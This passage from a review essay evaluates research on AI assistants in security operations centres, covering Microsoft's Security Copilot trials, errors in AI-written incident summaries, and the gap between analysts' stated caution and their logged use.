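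Still, learning from analysts has an advantage, because their choices reflect knowledge that sensors don't record. If one company's analysts never isolate machines after a certain type of alert, they may have a good reason, and the model can learn to avoid isolating them too without anyone writing the reason down. A model trained only in simulation couldn't learn such habits.

To avoid this circularity, a SOC could hide the recommendations for a random sample of alerts and have independent analysts investigate them thoroughly. It could also stage its own attacks, so that it knows the right answer in advance. The problem may spread to other research, because Microsoft has published a dataset of one million incidents that uses the verdicts of customers' analysts as "ground truth", and any model that other researchers test on it will be judged against those verdicts.

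### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

Copilot Guided Response is part of Security Copilot, which also uses language models to summarise incidents, explain scripts and write search queries. Microsoft has run several randomised trials of Security Copilot and its add-ons. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) lists an early one, by Edelman, Bono and colleagues, as a white paper from January 2024. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) adds trials of software that sorts suspicious emails.

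Two of the trials tested administrators, and network administrators may have to choose a security response. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, tested people on failed log-ins, faulty devices and device policies. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested 162 identity administrators on rules for who may log in and under what conditions. In both trials, one group had the AI tool and the other worked without it.

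| | IT administrators | Identity administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Troubleshooting log-ins and devices; managing device policies | Merging policies, finding gaps in them, planning their introduction and matching them to users |
| Accuracy with the tool | 34.5% better | 48% better |
| Time with the tool | 29.8% less | 43% less, at equal accuracy |

These are large effects, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much beforehand. The accuracy figures appear to be relative, so an improvement of 34.5% could mean a rise from 60% to 81%. On open questions, the IT administrators with Copilot also identified 146% more relevant facts in 61% less time. Language models are very good at listing facts quickly, so this result may reflect the tool's output more than the administrators' judgement.

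The summaries of the two trials mention no deliberately wrong advice and give no separate results for right and wrong advice. A large overall improvement can hide overreliance. Suppose administrators without the tool get 60 of 100 tasks right, including 12 of the 20 on which the tool would give bad advice. With the tool, they get 76 of the other 80 right but only 5 of those 20. Their total rises from 60 to 81, about the improvement that Bono and Xu report, even though bad advice more than halves their success on those 20 tasks.

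In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Bono, Grana and Xu studied real incidents rather than trials. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how a measure changes among adopters with how it changes elsewhere over the same period. If the average time to resolve an incident fell from 10 hours to 6 among organisations that adopted Copilot, and from 10 to 8 among others, the method would attribute 2 hours of the 4-hour drop to adoption. They found that adopting Copilot was associated with faster resolution but warn that they can't establish the cause, because an organisation that buys Copilot may also hire analysts or clean up its detection rules in the same month.

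Average resolution time can mislead on its own, because an analyst who closes a real attack as harmless after two minutes lowers it. The trials avoid this problem by scoring accuracy, but their participants weren't responding to live attacks. A study that scored the accuracy of analysts' decisions during live work would be more useful than either approach, but it would cost much more.

Microsoft sells Copilot, and its own researchers did this work. Random assignment stops a company from giving its tool to the better administrators, but the company can still choose tasks that suit the tool and decide which measures to emphasise. That is a good reason to want a trial by an outside team, preferably with planted errors, though it isn't evidence that these results are biased.

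### Errors in incident summaries

In *Integrating large language models into security incident response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied how incidents are summarised before a response is chosen, using 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues' account of the findings, summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote summaries together, the work could take less effort, and the results could be more readable and consistent.

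A summary can influence which response an operator chooses, even though it doesn't recommend any. If a summary of the finance laptop's incident leaves out a connection to the file server, an operator who reads only the summary will consider responses for the laptop alone. An omission is also harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing in the summary looks wrong. To find it, the operator would have to return to the original records, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

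### Stated caution and logged behaviour

Practitioners often describe themselves as cautious about AI. In *The impact of emerging AI practices on the cybersecurity workforce*, Wong, Luo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 professionals in 26 organisations. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts written on Reddit cybersecurity forums between December 2022 and September 2025. According to Banstola and colleagues, the two studies found substantial use of language models, along with worries about reliability, checking, data leaks and a lack of guidance from employers.

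Reddit posters mainly described using language models on their own initiative for low-risk work. Nath and colleagues found that unreliable answers and the effort of checking them limited how much autonomy posters would give the software. This broadly matches the eSentire logs, where analysts mostly asked for explanations and edits. But even asking only for an explanation can be risky, because the model may wrongly describe a malicious command as routine maintenance and lead the analyst to close a real attack as benign.

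Analysts can also limit an AI's autonomy while still relying heavily on its judgement. An analyst may insist that no software should isolate a machine without her approval, then approve every isolation it proposes. She would sound cautious in an interview and look highly reliant in the logs. Both impressions would be accurate, because she keeps the formal authority to approve each action but relies on the software to judge which machines to isolate.

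Researchers sometimes treat records of how practitioners use AI as interchangeable with practitioners' stated views. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) says that studies consistently find that practitioners view AI as augmenting their work rather than acting autonomously. It cites the ten-month study of 45 analysts, which recorded what they typed but didn't collect their views. The analysts had GPT-4 only as a chat window, so they couldn't have used it as an autonomous system even if they had wanted to.

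Chat logs can miss the checks that analysts make elsewhere. If an analyst reads GPT-4's explanation of a command and then looks up the manual page, the log won't show the second step. Someone who expresses worry about reliability in an interview may check everything or nothing. Other experiments give some reason to doubt that such worry leads to checking. Many members of the public never opened the sources behind an AI's answers, and players in the capture-the-flag competition reported less trust after an event in which they had delegated more and more work. However, neither group consisted of professional analysts who had to sign a report.

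Each source also leaves out different people. The eSentire analysts and the university analysts used the tools voluntarily, so their logs are weak evidence about colleagues who refused. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners and accepted only those with experience of language models. A study of how people use these models needs that requirement, but it excludes people who have avoided them. Reddit reaches a wider group, but its users choose what to post, and they are probably more likely to write about an unusually good or bad experience than an ordinary shift.

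The interviews, posts and logs come from different people at different times, so any differences between them could just as easily reflect different workplaces as a mismatch between what analysts say and what they do. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that worked with eSentire, plans a study that could help separate these explanations. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* announcement, the next phase will use two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' accounts of their experience. If the researchers can match each account to the same person's queries, they could see whether analysts who describe themselves as careful actually use the model differently. They would still need to know which of the model's answers were wrong.
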